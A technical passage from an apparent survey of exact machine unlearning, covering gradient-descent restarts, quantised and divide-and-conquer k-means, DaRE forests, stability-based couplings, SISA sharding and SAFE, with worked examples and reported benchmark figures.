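$$\frac{d}{dw}\left[(w^2-1)^2 + 2w\right] = 4w^3 - 4w + 2,$$

which is zero only near $w = -1.19$. Training with small steps ends there from every start. Without the record, the slope is $4w(w^2 - 1)$, and the loss has two equally deep minima, at −1 and +1, with a hump between them at 0.

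Let retraining start from a random weight that is as likely to be positive as negative. It slides to +1 from a positive start and to −1 from a negative one, so it ends at each half the time. The restart begins at −1.19, on the outer slope of the left valley, and ends at −1 every time. If the deleted record had added $-2w$ instead, everything would be mirrored:

| Term added by the deleted record | Old model | After a restart | After retraining |
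|---|---|---|---|
| $2w$ | −1.19 | always −1 | −1 or +1, equally often |
| $-2w$ | +1.19 | always +1 | −1 or +1, equally often |

Retraining could have produced a restarted model at −1, so the model passes Cao and Yang's test. It fails Ginart and colleagues' definition, because retraining would produce −1 only half the time, while restarting always produces it. Anyone who knows that the operator uses restarts, and that the deleted record added either $2w$ or $-2w$, can also tell which it added from the sign of the new weight. This is possible because the deleted record determined the restart's starting point, which retraining would have chosen at random.

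Tossing a coin to choose between the valleys would fix the problem in this example, because the odds are known to be even. But for a model with many valleys of different widths, estimating the odds would take many retraining runs.

K-means often falls outside Cao and Yang's argument. The k-means++ method that Ginart and colleagues use picks random data points as starting centres. The final centres are averages, so they are rarely centres the method could have started from. Ginart and colleagues retrain from scratch if the deleted point was one of the original starting centres. Cao and Yang accept that a restart may be incomplete when it begins from a state the algorithm could not have started from, but they expect such cases to be rare because iterative algorithms have to converge robustly anyway. However, an algorithm that always converges can still reach different results from different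 starting points.

### Neural networks

The retained loss in that example is that of a very small neural network, which multiplies its input $x$ by $w$ twice and so predicts $w^2 x$. Its squared error on a record with input 1 and target 1 is $(w^2 - 1)^2$. This loss is convex in the prediction but not in the weight, because it is 0 at $w = -1$ and $w = 1$ but 1 at $w = 0$. Both minima give the same predictions here, but the minima of a larger network may give different ones.

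In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a change could send a network into a different valley. They partly trained a network, copied it, altered the copy slightly and then trained both with identical randomness. They measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the loss were convex, it could never rise above the line joining its values at the two ends, so a rise above that line means that the networks ended in different valleys. Altering a single weight early in training reliably caused such a rise, but the same change later in training did not do so reliably.

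Leaving a record out of training changes the weights from the first step that would have used it, so retraining may end near a different minimum from the original run even with the same random seed. A run restarted from the original run's final weights will tend to stay near the minimum reached with the deleted record, because small changes no longer redirect training at that stage.

Bourtoule and colleagues give four reasons why unlearning is hard for such models. First, nobody has a good way to measure how a single record affected the weights. The available estimates, called influence functions, require second derivatives that take a lot of computation, and it is unclear how to adapt them to deep networks. Second, training is random, because the algorithm draws small batches in a new random order on each pass and parallel computations may finish in an unpredictable order. Third, training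 is incremental, so each update depends on every update before it. Fourth, many different sets of weights can minimise the training loss, and gradient descent may end at any of them. Bourtoule and colleagues call this loss convex, which can only be true of it as a function of the predictions, because a convex function has no separate minima.

With a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, most of these difficulties would disappear. Random batches and dependent updates would change the path to the minimum but not the minimum itself, and an operator wouldn't need to know how a record had affected training in order to remove its influence. In a neural network, the path affects the result. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, found that language models fine-tuned in stages on the same four datasets, but in different orders,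 behaved differently under the same unlearning procedure.

Large networks have a further problem, which also appeared in the regression with two weights. A network with enough weights can fit every training record perfectly, and the loss gradient on each record is then zero. Block and colleagues prove that an update built from loss gradients at the old weights, on either the retained or the deleted records, leaves such a model unchanged apart from any noise the update adds.

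In practice the fit is rarely perfect, so continued training on the retained data does move the weights, but slowly. Block and colleagues trained a shallow network on points from a sine curve together with forget points whose targets were all 1.5. They then continued training on the sine points alone and recorded the largest gap between the network's output and the curve. The median gap over 20 trials was 3.38 after 10 passes through the data, 1.85 after 100 and still 1.58 after 1,000, although the curve only runs between −1 and 1. Their method, which also pushes the network towards the smallest weights that fit the retained data, reduced the gap to 0.84. These figures measure how much distortion remained relative to the sine curve, not how far the network was from a retrained one.

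### When the solver stops early

Even a strongly convex loss guarantees an exact restart only if the solver reaches the minimum. Gradient descent generally just approaches it. Neel and colleagues use a standard bound for a loss that is $m$-strongly convex and whose slope changes at a rate of at most $M$. With a suitable step size, the distance from the minimum $\theta^*$ after $T$ steps satisfies

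$$\|\theta_T - \theta^*\| \;\le\; \left(\frac{M - m}{M + m}\right)^{T} \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|.$$

If $m = 1$ and $M = 9$, each step multiplies the bound by 0.8, so 31 steps reduce it a thousandfold. The bound doesn't reach zero, and what remains depends on the starting point $\theta_0$.

On the numbers 2 and 4, with the earlier step size of 0.25, each step halves the distance to 3.

| Steps | Restart from 5 | Retraining from 0 |
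|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.125 | 2.8125 |
| 10 | 3.002 | 2.997 |

The learning algorithm $A$ includes its stopping rule, so if the rule is to stop after ten steps, the correct answer is 2.997, and the restart gives a different value. The restarted model is also above 3 because the 9 had raised the old model's value. The difference is tiny and would hardly affect a prediction, but it still depends on the deleted record.

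The SVM method has no such gap, because it computes each step exactly, up to rounding, and reaches the optimum in finitely many steps. Ridge regression has a formula for its minimum. Neel and colleagues observe that deterministic deletion of the kind Cao and Yang studied suits "only very structured problems".

When deletions arrive one after another, each restart inherits the error left by the one before. Suppose each request moves the minimum by at most $\Delta$ and each restart multiplies the distance from the minimum by $q$, which is less than 1. If the error before a request is $e$, the error after it is at most $q(e + \Delta)$. Starting from a fully trained model, it therefore never exceeds

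$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,\Delta,$$

however many requests arrive. With $q = 0.1$, that is about a ninth of $\Delta$. Neel and colleagues use a bound of this kind to decide how much random noise will hide the remaining difference, which gives a probabilistic guarantee in place of an exact one.

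## Stable models, where most deletions change nothing

After ten steps of gradient descent on the numbers 2 and 4, the restarted model was at 3.002 and the freshly trained one at 2.997. Both round to 3.0 at one decimal place, so if rounding is part of the learning algorithm, the deleted 9 no longer affects the result. But rounding doesn't always remove the difference, since 3.051 rounds to 3.1 and 3.049 rounds to 3.0.

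Several exact methods therefore use a learning algorithm whose output rarely depends on any one record. On each deletion request, the operator uses little compute to check whether training without the record would have ended differently. If it would have, the operator recomputes the model. Otherwise the operator keeps the old model, which is also the correct retrained one. The result is exact either way, but the running time is random, so Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, compare this to a Las Vegas algorithm. They liken Neel and colleagues' noisy restart to a Monte Carlo algorithm, which has a fixed running time but gives an approximate result.

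### Rounding the centres of clusters

Ginart and colleagues applied the idea to k-means. Their version, quantised k-means, rounds the cluster centres to a lattice, a regular grid whose neighbouring points are a distance $\epsilon$ apart in each coordinate. (Probabilistic guarantees use the same letter for a different quantity.) Training has four steps:

1. Pick $k$ data points as starting centres with k-means++ and save them.
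2. Assign every point to its nearest centre and compute the mean of each cluster.
3. Shift the whole lattice by a random amount in each coordinate, then round each mean to the nearest lattice point.
4. Save the means, the shift, the rounded centres and the cluster sizes, and return to step 2 with the rounded centres.

To delete a point, the operator first checks whether it was a starting centre. If it was, the operator retrains from scratch. If not, the operator goes through the saved passes in order. For each pass, the operator removes the point from the mean of the cluster it belonged to, rounds the new mean with the saved shift and compares the result with the saved centre. If the two differ in any pass, the operator retrains. Otherwise the final centres stay the same, and the operator only updates the saved means and cluster sizes.

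Subtraction failed for gradient descent because each step depended on the results of earlier steps. Rounding can stop a deletion's effect on one pass from carrying into the next. If the rounded centres from the first pass are unchanged, the second pass starts from the same centres as retraining would, and every remaining point joins the same cluster as it did originally.

Suppose a cluster of 1,001 points has a mean of 0.5 in one coordinate, and the operator deletes a point at 1. The new mean is 499.5/1,000 = 0.4995. With a lattice spacing of 0.05, the two means round differently only if a rounding boundary falls in the 0.0005 gap between them. Because the lattice's shift is random, the chance is 0.0005/0.05, or 1%. On a fixed lattice, a boundary might lie at 0.4998, and this deletion would then certainly change the centre.

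Retraining after a failed check has to reuse the saved shifts. In the example, a fresh training run without the point has a 1% chance of drawing a shift that puts a boundary in the gap, and exactly those shifts fail the check. If the operator then draws a new shift, it has only a 1% chance of putting a boundary there, so the centres that belong to such shifts would appear once in 10,000 deletions instead of once in 100. The procedure that Ginart and colleagues published draws new shifts, and their proof treats the shifts that pass the check as if they were typical. Reusing the saved shifts removes this bias without extra computation.

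### Where the bound comes from

For data with $d$ coordinates, each between 0 and 1, Ginart and colleagues bound the expected time for $m$ deletions by

$$O\!\left(\frac{m^2 d^{5/2}}{\epsilon}\right),$$

treating the number of clusters $k$ and the number of passes $T$ as constants. The bound multiplies the chance of retraining by its cost.

A point with $d$ coordinates between 0 and 1 has length at most $\sqrt{d}$. The algorithm pads small clusters with their previous centre, so that each mean behaves as if it averaged at least $\gamma n/k$ points, where $\gamma$ is a fixed fraction. Deleting one point therefore moves a mean by at most $k\sqrt{d}/(\gamma n)$. A move of length $s$ changes the rounded centre with probability at most $2ds/\epsilon$, because any of the $d$ coordinates may cross a boundary. Over $T$ passes, the chance that one deletion forces retraining is at most

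$$\frac{2Tk\,d^{3/2}}{\gamma\,\epsilon\, n}.$$

For $m$ deletions, the chance that at least one fails the check is at most $m$ times the chance for a single deletion. Each retraining takes on the order of $nd$ operations, and the proof uses the pessimistic assumption that if any check fails, all $m$ requests need retraining. Multiplying the failure probability, $m\,d^{3/2}/(\epsilon n)$, by the retraining work, $m\,nd$, gives the bound.

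The number of records cancels out because a larger dataset makes retraining slower but also rarer, in the same proportion. The exponent 5/2 is the sum of 1/2 for the length of a point, 1 for the coordinates that may cross a boundary, and 1 for the time retraining takes. Halving the spacing doubles the number of boundaries, which doubles the bound.

### Divide-and-conquer k-means and the benchmark

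Ginart and colleagues also propose divide-and-conquer k-means, which repeats a small part of the computation for every deletion. It assigns each point at random to one of $w$ groups, runs k-means separately in each group, and then runs k-means on the pooled centres to get the final ones. To delete a point, the operator reruns k-means in that point's group and then on the pooled centres.

The paper's rule of thumb for $w$, $n^{0.3}$ rounded to a power of two, gives 32 groups for MNIST's 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A deletion then involves about 1,875 images and 320 pooled centres, which together are roughly a twenty-seventh of the original number of points. The measured speed-up was 25-fold.

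Deletion requests must be independent of the random grouping. If an adversary could see the groups and kept deleting points from the first one, the grouping of the remaining points would no longer be uniformly random, and the result would not be exact. With quantised k-means, an adversary who knows the saved state can instead eliminate the speed advantage by always deleting a starting centre.

Ginart and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets. On each, they deleted 1,000 randomly chosen points one at a time and updated the model after every deletion. The baseline retrained ordinary k-means each time. In the table, a loss of 1.10 means that the points' total squared distance from their nearest centres was 10% higher than with ordinary k-means.

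| Dataset | Records | Coordinates | Speed-up, quantised | Speed-up, divide-and-conquer | Loss, quantised | Loss, divide-and-conquer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet (network traffic) | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584 | 71 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Gaussian (synthetic) | 100,000 | 25 | 526 | 34 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Celltype (gene activity) | 12,009 | 10 | 163 | 16 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Postures (hand positions) | 74,975 | 15 | 64 | 23 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
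| Covtype (forest maps) | 15,120 | 52 | 13 | 13 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2 | 25 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

The times include the first training run, so even instant deletion would have been only about 1,000 times faster than retraining after every request. On Botnet, quantised k-means took 1,040 seconds in total, compared with about 608 seconds for a single run of the baseline. That leaves time for less than one retraining across all 1,000 requests. On MNIST, quantised k-means took 45% as long as retraining after every request.

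Most of the gap comes from dimension. The chance of retraining grows with $d^{3/2}/n$, which is about 300 times higher for MNIST than for Botnet. The rule of thumb for the spacing partly compensates with a coarser lattice, 1/8 for MNIST against 1/32 for Botnet, but MNIST still needed frequent retraining and lost more quality. Quantised k-means also matched the true digits less well than ordinary k-means, scoring 0.459 against 0.494, where 1 is a perfect match. Divide-and-conquer k-means also scored 0.494, and its speed-up depends much less on dimension because extra coordinates slow down partial and full reruns alike.

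The bound predicts this pattern better than it predicts actual times. With the settings for Botnet, it puts the chance that a single deletion forces retraining at no more than 43, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Real deletions move the centres much less than the worst case allows. The predicted ranking is also imperfect, since Postures has the lowest $d^{3/2}/n$ of the six datasets but only the fourth-highest speed-up. Its running time varied widely between repeats.

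### Decision forests that rebuild only some branches

A model that already consists of discrete choices doesn't need rounding. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a record, each comparing one attribute with a threshold, until the record reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. At each branching point, or node, training picks the test that best separates the two labels, and removing one record rarely changes which test that is.

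A common way to score a question is the Gini index. If the question divides the records $D$ at a node into a left part $D_\ell$ and a right part $D_r$, and $p_b$ is the share of positive labels in part $b$, the score is

$$G = \sum_{b \in \{\ell,\, r\}} \frac{|D_b|}{|D|}\; 2p_b(1 - p_b),$$

and lower is better. Suppose question A divides 100 records into 50 with 40 positives and 50 with 10 positives, while question B divides them into 40 with 32 positives and 60 with 18. A scores 0.320 and B scores 0.380. If the operator deletes a positive record that is on the left under both questions, the scores become 0.322 and 0.383. A is still the best question, so this node stays the same.

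These scores can be computed from counts alone. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, store the counts at every node of a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many trees, and keep a list of the training records at each leaf. To delete a record, the operator follows its path down each tree, lowers the counts and rescores the questions. If a different question now scores best at a node, the operator collects the records from the leaves below and rebuilds only that part of the tree.

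Two further changes reduce the computation that deletions require. First, to limit the number of counts, each node considers only a random sample of thresholds per attribute. Brophy and Lowd found that 5 to 25 were enough for accurate predictions. If a deletion makes one of these thresholds unusable, the operator draws a replacement. Second, nodes at the top of the tree can pick both attribute and threshold at random, without looking at the labels. Rebuilding these nodes takes the most computation because most of the data lie below them, but they need rebuilding only if a deletion leaves one side of the split empty.

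Brophy and Lowd tested these forests, which they call DaRE (data removal-enabled) forests, on 13 real datasets and one synthetic dataset, each with two classes. They counted how many deletions a forest completed in the time of one full retraining. In one set of tests, they deleted records at random. In another, they repeatedly drew 1,000 candidate records and deleted the one that would force the most rebuilding. The table gives geometric means over the 14 datasets.

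| Forest | Random deletions | Costliest of 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No random nodes | 257 | 52 |
| Random upper nodes, allowing up to 1 percentage point of lost accuracy in tuning | 1,272 | 263 |

On the largest dataset, 11 million records from particle physics, retraining took 1.3 hours. A forest with three layers of random nodes averaged 0.283 seconds per deletion, and its test error was only 0.5% higher than without random nodes. The speed-up varied greatly, though, and without random nodes it was only sixfold on the slowest dataset. If a deletion changed the best question at the root of every tree, it would take as long as retraining.

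Including the training data, the forests also used 6 to 26 times as much memory as a standard forest. Brophy and Lowd prove that deletion is exact, but they chose the depth of the trees and the number of thresholds by cross-validation on the full data. As with the penalty in Schelter's ridge regression, strict exactness would require repeating that choice.

### Coupling the old run to the retrained one

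Ullah and colleagues found a general measure of how often a method of this kind has to recompute. The total-variation distance between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes $R$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_{R}\, |P(R) - Q(R)|.$$

A learning algorithm is $\rho$-TV-stable if adding or removing one record never moves its output distribution by more than $\rho$ in this distance.

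Suppose training on all the data gives model U 99% of the time and model V 1% of the time, while retraining without a record would give U 97% of the time and V 3% of the time. The distance between the two distributions is 0.02. An operator can match the retraining probabilities with less computation than retraining after every deletion. If the old model is V, the operator keeps it. If it is U, the operator keeps it with probability 97/99 and otherwise switches to V. The result is U with probability $0.99 \times 97/99 = 0.97$ and V with probability 0.03, exactly as in retraining, but the model changes only 2% of the time.

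A joint plan like this for the old and new outcomes is called a coupling. The one above is maximal, meaning no other coupling changes the model less often. For any two distributions, the lowest possible probability of a change equals the total-variation distance between them. So an unstable algorithm can't have an exact deletion method that usually leaves the model unchanged. Ullah and colleagues show that quantised k-means fits this scheme, with the shared lattice shift as the coupling.

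For gradient descent on random batches, the simplest coupling uses the choice of batches. Let each of $T$ steps use $b$ records drawn at random from $n$. If the deleted record was never in a batch, the run is also a valid run on the retained data, and the operator keeps the model. Otherwise the operator resumes training from the first step that used the record. The chance of having to resume is at most $Tb/n$, the number of passes through the data. This bound reaches 1 at one full pass, and the method works only when training uses much less than the whole dataset.

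A second method adds random Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step, so that a step taken with the record could plausibly have occurred without it. After a deletion, the operator looks at the steps that used the record, replaces it in each batch with a randomly chosen retained record and computes the new average gradient $g'$. Let $g$ be the old average, $\xi$ the noisy gradient that training used and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The operator keeps the step with probability

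$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\|g - \xi\|^2 - \|g' - \xi\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right\}.$$

The exponential is the likelihood of $\xi$ without the record divided by its likelihood with it. With $g = 0$, $g' = 0.2$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\xi = -0.5$, the operator keeps the step with probability 0.89. Otherwise, it reflects $\xi$ about the midpoint between $g$ and $g'$, which turns −0.5 into 0.7, and retrains from there on the retained data. The reflection works because the two bell curves are mirror images. It supplies the outcomes that retraining would produce more often than the original run did, as the switch from U to V does in the smaller example.

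Checking one step at a time triggers recomputation about $\sqrt{T}$ times as often as a maximal coupling would. Ullah and colleagues therefore use an accelerated form of gradient descent that needs fewer steps.

Stability also limits accuracy. For smooth convex losses with bounded slopes, Ullah and colleagues bound how far the average loss can be from its minimum if the operator retrains for a fraction $\rho$ of requests. Ignoring constants, the gap is at most $1/\sqrt{\rho n}$ for the method without noise and at most $(\sqrt{d}/(\rho n))^{4/5}$ for the one with noise. With a million records, the first bound is 0.001 if the operator retrains for every request and 0.01 if it retrains for one in a hundred. Ullah and colleagues also prove that if $\rho$ falls below about $1/n$, no stable algorithm can guarantee better accuracy than one that ignores its data.

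Convexity matters only for these accuracy bounds. The deletion procedure remains exact for any loss that is a sum over records, including a neural network's, and capping the length of each gradient limits the chance of recomputation. But without convexity, the resulting model is not guaranteed to be accurate.

The paper's experiments cover only a convex problem, logistic regression on MNIST, with 300 deletions and 300 insertions. Training took 200 steps of 50 images each, a sixth of a pass through the data, so even without noise at most about one deletion in six required any retraining. Adding a little noise reduced retrainings by a larger proportion than it reduced accuracy.

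Later work extends this coupling idea to other kinds of training. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to learning from a sequence of actions and rewards, and *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) applies it to models that many parties train together without pooling their data.

### Why stability runs out in large models

A rounded training run survives a deletion only if none of its rounded values changes. One changed value alters the model, and with it the gradients at every later step. Ullah and colleagues analyse gradient descent that rounds every gradient to a lattice of spacing $\tau$, and bound the chance that one deletion changes the run by

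$$\frac{4GTd}{n\tau},$$

where $G$ is the greatest length of a single record's gradient. Take a network with a billion weights that trains for 100,000 steps on a billion records. To keep this bound at 1%, the spacing would have to be 40 million times $G$.

That figure is too pessimistic, because a change of limited length can't be large in every coordinate at once. Adding up each coordinate's chance of crossing a boundary replaces $4d$ with $2\sqrt{d}$, which reduces the required spacing to about 630 times $G$. But the random error from rounding to such a coarse lattice would still far exceed the gradient. Even in k-means, which has far fewer parameters, Ginart and colleagues found that the loss rose rapidly as the spacing approached 1, the full range of the data.

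Adding noise has the same problem. Under the accuracy bounds for convex losses, the noisy method beats the one without noise only if $d$ is below about $(\rho n)^{3/4}$. For a billion weights, $\rho n$ must exceed $10^{12}$, so an operator who wanted to retrain for one request in a hundred would need at least $10^{14}$ records. The method without noise doesn't depend on the number of weights, but it requires that most records were never used in training.

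Changing a question in a decision forest affects only the branch below it, whereas changing a weight in an ordinary neural network can affect every prediction and every later update. Ginart and colleagues recommend rounding for models with few parameters relative to the number of records and warn that it works poorly for overparameterised ones. They suggest that rounded gradient updates might still work for neural networks trained with larger batches and fewer steps, but that approximate deletion may suit large networks better.

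## Splitting the data among separate models (SISA)

Divide-and-conquer k-means deletes a point quickly because the point belongs to one small group, and the operator can leave the other groups alone. Bourtoule and colleagues apply a similar idea to neural networks in SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. They train several networks on separate parts of the data and let them vote on each prediction. A record directly affects only the network trained on it, so the operator retrains that network and keeps the rest. Sharding works with any kind of model, but slicing helps only models that can continue learning when new data arrive, which excludes ordinary decision trees.

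### How SISA trains and deletes

Training and prediction have four steps:

1. Assign every record at random to one of $S$ shards, and within its shard to one of $R$ slices.
2. For each shard, start a separate sub-model from random weights, train it on the first slice and save a checkpoint.
3. Add the second slice, continue training on both slices and save another checkpoint. Repeat until the sub-model has trained on the whole shard.
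4. To classify a new input, run all $S$ sub-models and return the label with the most votes.

The sub-models never exchange gradients. In ordinary distributed training, processors also work on separate portions of the data, but they pool their gradients, so each record influences every weight.

Suppose someone asks to delete a record in the third slice of shard 7. The operator removes the record, loads the sub-model's checkpoint from after the second slice, and repeats the rest of that shard's training. The new run replaces the later checkpoints, which still depend on the record. If the record was in the first slice, the sub-model must restart from new random weights.

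The result is exact because the loaded checkpoint depends only on slices that never contained the record, all later training is rerun without the record, and the other sub-models never trained on it. The random assignment must also have the same distribution as in a fresh training run, which it does if each record is assigned to a shard and slice independently of the others. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an even split in their analysis. After several deletions, the shards from an even split have unequal sizes, which a fresh even split would not produce, so independent assignment is safer.

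The voting rule must not learn from the training data, or it would need unlearning as well. Bourtoule and colleagues considered an extra model that learns which sub-models to rely on, but the gain in accuracy was too small to justify retraining it after deletions.

Here the learning algorithm $A$ is the whole procedure, including all its sub-models. SISA therefore reproduces a retrained ensemble, which may be much less accurate than a single network trained on all the retained data.

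### The cost of one deletion

Bourtoule and colleagues measure cost by the number of records that the operator has to process again, having checked on three datasets that training time grows in proportion to it. With $N$ records in $S$ shards and no slices, one pass through the affected shard covers about $N/S$ records. By the $i$-th request, each shard has lost $(i-1)/S$ records on average, and the request removes one more. For $K$ requests handled one at a time, the expected total is

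$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{N}{S} - 1 - \frac{i-1}{S}\right) = \left(\frac{N}{S} - 1\right)K - \frac{K(K-1)}{2S}.$$

When $K$ is small compared with $N$, this is close to $KN/S$. Retraining a single model after each request would take about $KN$, so sharding is about $S$ times faster.

Slicing saves less. Take a shard of $D$ records whose sub-model would normally train for 10 passes, processing $10D$ records. With four slices, the same amount of work allows four passes at each stage, because $4 \times (\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac34 + 1)D = 10D$. The cost of a deletion depends on where the record is:

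| Slice containing the record | Stages to rerun | Records processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | $10D$ |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | $9D$ |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | $7D$ |
| 4 | 4 | $4D$ |

The average is $7.5D$, three quarters of the full cost. In general, if the sub-model would train for $e'$ passes without slices, the expected cost with $R$ slices is

$$e'D\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}\right).$$

The average speed-up from slicing stays below 1.5×, however many slices there are, because the late stages use nearly the whole shard, take most of the time, and must be rerun for almost every deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues found little further gain beyond about 20 slices.

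With 20 shards of 50 slices each, one deletion takes on average about a thirtieth of a full training run.

### Why batches are harder

An operator who collects requests and handles them together has to retrain every shard that contains at least one of the records. A given shard escapes all $B$ requests with probability $(1 - 1/S)^B$, so the expected number of affected shards is

$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{B}\right).$$

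With 20 shards, 39 requests hit about 17 of them. Tavory and colleagues note that a batch of $B$ requests hits almost all $S$ shards once $B$ reaches about $S \log S$, which is about 60 requests for 20 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped saving time at the same point, when the number of requests reached three times the number of shards.

Slices also help less in a batch, because retraining has to start from the earliest affected slice. If $k$ requests fall in the same shard and there are many slices, the average share of that shard's training to repeat is

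$$1 - \frac{2}{(k+1)(k+2)},$$

which is two thirds for one request and nine tenths for three.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested batches of deletions with 20 shards and 50 slices. The forget set was always about 0.003% of the dataset, so larger datasets had more deletion requests. Purchase contains shopping records in two classes, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The table compares the reported speed-ups with those calculated from the formulas above.

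| Dataset | Records | Requests | Expected shards hit | Speed-up from formulas | Reported speed-up | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 128,545 | 4 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 8.01 | 16.7 |
| Purchase | 250,000 | 8 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 4.63 | under 2 |
| SVHN | 604,833 | 18 | 12.1 | 2.2 | 2.45 | under 2 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 39 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 1.36 | 19.45 (top-5) |

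The number of requests accounts for most of the differences in speed. The Mini-ImageNet experiment used the same kind of images and the same network design as the ImageNet experiment, but its four requests left most shards untouched.

These speed-ups compare SISA with retraining once after the whole batch of requests. If the model had been updated immediately after each of the 39 ImageNet requests, SISA would have needed the equivalent of about 1.3 full training runs, against 39 for ordinary retraining. Sharding is therefore most useful when requests can't wait. UK Biobank's roughly 800 withdrawals over ten years would almost certainly affect all 20 shards if the operator handled them in one batch, so sharding would save nothing. If the operator handled them one at a time, SISA would need the equivalent of about 27 full training runs instead of 800.

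Bourtoule and colleagues defend the small batches by citing Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, where requests covered about one record in a million. UK Biobank's rate over its first ten years was about 1,600 times higher.

An operator who can predict which people will ask for deletion can group their records in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this on SVHN by dividing the records among three imaginary countries, one of which had ten times the deletion rate of the largest. They sorted the records by probability of deletion and started a new shard whenever the expected number of requests reached a threshold. This left fewer records to retrain on, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards. They also warn that predictions may become less fair if one group is especially likely to request deletion and its records all go into the same shards.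 The method is also less strictly exact, because repeating the sort without a deleted record could move the later shard boundaries.

### What the ensemble gives up

Splitting the data weakens each sub-model. With 20 shards, a Purchase sub-model has about 6,250 training records per class and an SVHN sub-model about 3,000, but an ImageNet sub-model has only 64. A large network can easily memorise so few examples without learning what the class looks like in general. Even on the simpler datasets, accuracy fell by more than five points when Bourtoule and colleagues used more than 20 shards.

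Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy. On ImageNet, SISA was consistently more accurate than a network trained on one shard with the rest of the data discarded, an alternative that takes less computation and needs retraining only when a request concerns that shard. Averaging the sub-models' probabilities worked better than counting votes, because voting discards each sub-model's second choice. A single network trained on all the data had a top-5 accuracy of 92.87%, meaning that the correct label was among its five most probable for that share of images. Averaging reduced SISA's mean loss against this figure from 16.14 points to 11.77.

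Transfer learning reduced the accuracy loss further. Bourtoule and colleagues started every sub-model from a network already trained on ImageNet, then trained each on a shard of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With ten shards, the ensemble's top-1 accuracy was about four percentage points below a single network's, and its top-5 accuracy was less than one point below. This method can delete only CIFAR-100 records, because the ImageNet photographs influenced every sub-model's starting point.

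The operator also has to store the checkpoints, which number 1,000 for 20 shards of 50 slices each. A checkpoint of ResNet-50, the network used for ImageNet, takes up about 100 megabytes, so all 1,000 take up about 100 gigabytes. At the cloud prices that Bourtoule and colleagues quote, storing them costs 2 to 6 dollars a month, while the cheapest graphics processors rent for 25 to 90 cents an hour. Storage is therefore a minor expense for networks of this size, but it grows with the number of weights and becomes a serious expense for language models.

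Each prediction also takes about 20 times as much computation as it would with a single network the size of one sub-model, because every input has to pass through all 20 sub-models. This extra computation is needed even if nobody ever asks for deletion.

### Letting shards share data

More shards mean less retraining per deletion but weaker sub-models. In *SAFE*, Dukler, Bowman and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce this trade-off by letting some sub-models train on more than one shard. They use a shard graph, in which an arrow from shard $i$ to shard $j$ means that sub-model $i$ also trains on shard $j$. Deleting a record from shard $j$ then requires retraining sub-model $j$ and every sub-model whose shard has an arrow to shard $j$.

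The pattern of arrows determines how much data is needed for retraining after a deletion. If every shard points to $d$ others at random, about $d$ sub-models need retraining, and each uses a different set of about $d$ shards, so together they need data from around $d^2$ shards. If the shards instead form closed groups of $d$, where every shard points to all the others in its group, the affected sub-models all use the same $d$ shards. SAFE uses closed groups for this reason.

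A closed group involves as much data as one shard $d$ times larger, so grouping alone has no advantage over using fewer shards. The advantage comes from choosing which classes share a group. With a budget of 64 groups, ordinary sharding gives each group a sixty-fourth of the images from every class. SAFE can instead split the data into 16 parts and divide the classes in each part among four groups. Each group then has a quarter of the classes but four times as many images of each. This works because each classifier decides only whether an image belongs to one class, so it doesn't need examples of every other class.

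Training hundreds of full networks would be impractical, so Dukler and colleagues train small adapters on top of one frozen encoder. They also add a classifier that compares an image's features with the average features of each class. When an image is deleted, the operator can remove its features from the average for its class.

They tested SAFE on seven image datasets against a version of SISA that used the same encoder and adapters but no slicing. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. Accuracy was 85.0% without sharding and 77.0% using the class averages alone.

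| Method | 8 shards | 64 shards | 256 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 81.4 | 68.5 | 63.3 |
| SISA with class averages | 81.4 | 69.3 | 73.8 |
| SAFE | 82.8 | 79.4 | 77.6 |

At 64 shards, adding class averages to SISA raises its accuracy by less than a point, so SAFE's grouping makes a large difference. At 256 shards, SAFE beats SISA by 14.3 points, and the class averages account for 10.5 of them. SAFE is only 0.6 points better than the class averages alone, which need no retraining. On Stanford Cars, whose images differ most from those the encoder had trained on, SAFE scored 36.2% with 256 shards, the class averages scored 41.0%, and a model without sharding scored 75.7%. The SAFE figures are the best from several shard graphs, which gives SAFE some advantage.

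### When people choose deletions after seeing the model

Like divide-and-conquer k-means, SISA is exact only if deletion requests are independent of the random choices made in training. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta et al., 2021) points out that people may ask for deletion because they dislike what a published model reveals about them. The published model depends on those random choices, so these adaptive requests may too.

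Gupta and colleagues use duplicate records to show how this breaks the guarantee. In a simplified version of their example, the data is split into two shards, and each sub-model is a lookup table that votes on an input only if the input occurs in its shard. Ann and Ben have contributed identical records, which are equally likely to be in the same shard or in different shards. The model's output shows one vote for that input if they are in the same shard and two if they are not.

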